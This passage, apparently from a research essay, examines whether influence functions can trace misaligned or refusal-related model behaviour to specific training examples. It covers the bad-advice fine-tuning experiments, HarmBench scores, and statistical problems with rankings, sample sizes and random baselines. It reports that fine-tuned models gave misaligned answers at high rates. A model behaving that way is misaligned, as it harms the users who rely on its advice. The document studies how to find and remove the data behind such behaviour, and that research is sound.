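Differences in the training data may explain much of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a small dataset in which every example gave bad advice, while Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of a general dataset. If a behaviour depends weakly on many examples, those left after a small removal can still teach it, which is masking on a large scale. Even in the bad-advice experiment, training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced roughly the full misalignment rate. The behaviour may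 also come from earlier training, with fine-tuning only making it more common. In that case, filtering the fine-tuning data would not remove its source.

An example can also be influential without containing the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, so they could check that the models had learned it from those sentences. Influence functions selected examples that were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. Someone who finds no harmful content in the top-ranked examples therefore can't conclude that the ranking is wrong, and needs to retrain the model to find out.

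### The right order and the right size

Most of these experiments test whether a method ranks examples correctly, which isn't enough to predict a safety score. Suppose a method predicts that removing batches A, B and C will lower a harmful-response rate by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and the actual falls are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The Spearman correlation is 1, but a developer who relied on the predictions to bring the rate down from 12% to 10% would remove batch B and end up at 11.8%.

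Some methods score training examples without trying to predict how much removing them would change a result. In one version of their method, Paulo and colleagues use the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths and gives a number between −1 and 1. Sindlinger and colleagues also normalise their scores, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Such scores can help a developer choose which examples to inspect or remove, but they can't be read as percentage-point changes in the result.

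Retraining on a few subsets could provide a factor for converting scores to percentage points, but the factor may not hold for larger changes. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, and so do their influence scores. The predicted linear effect of removing all 5,900 examples of bad advice is therefore zero. Removing them would actually leave the original OLMo model, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Multiplying the predicted zero by a conversion factor estimated from removing 5% of the data would not correct this error.

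A developer can still use influence scores to choose a set and then retrain without it, as with AMIP. But one retrained model is weaker evidence than a refitted regression, because another run on the same data could give a different score. In the bad-advice experiment, each model gave 440 answers. If the answers are independent, a rate near 45% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points from sampling alone, and the difference between two single models has a standard error of up to 3.4 points. With only one model on each side, the fall from 45% to 40% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging 12 models on each side reduces the sampling error in the difference to about 1 point, although differences between training runs add to the total error.

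The comparison should also include models trained without a random set of examples of the same size, since removing any examples can change the score. In Luo and colleagues' HarmBench results, random deletion lowered the score by 3.5 points. Deleting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered it by 1.6 points, which might have seemed to confirm the prediction without the random comparison.
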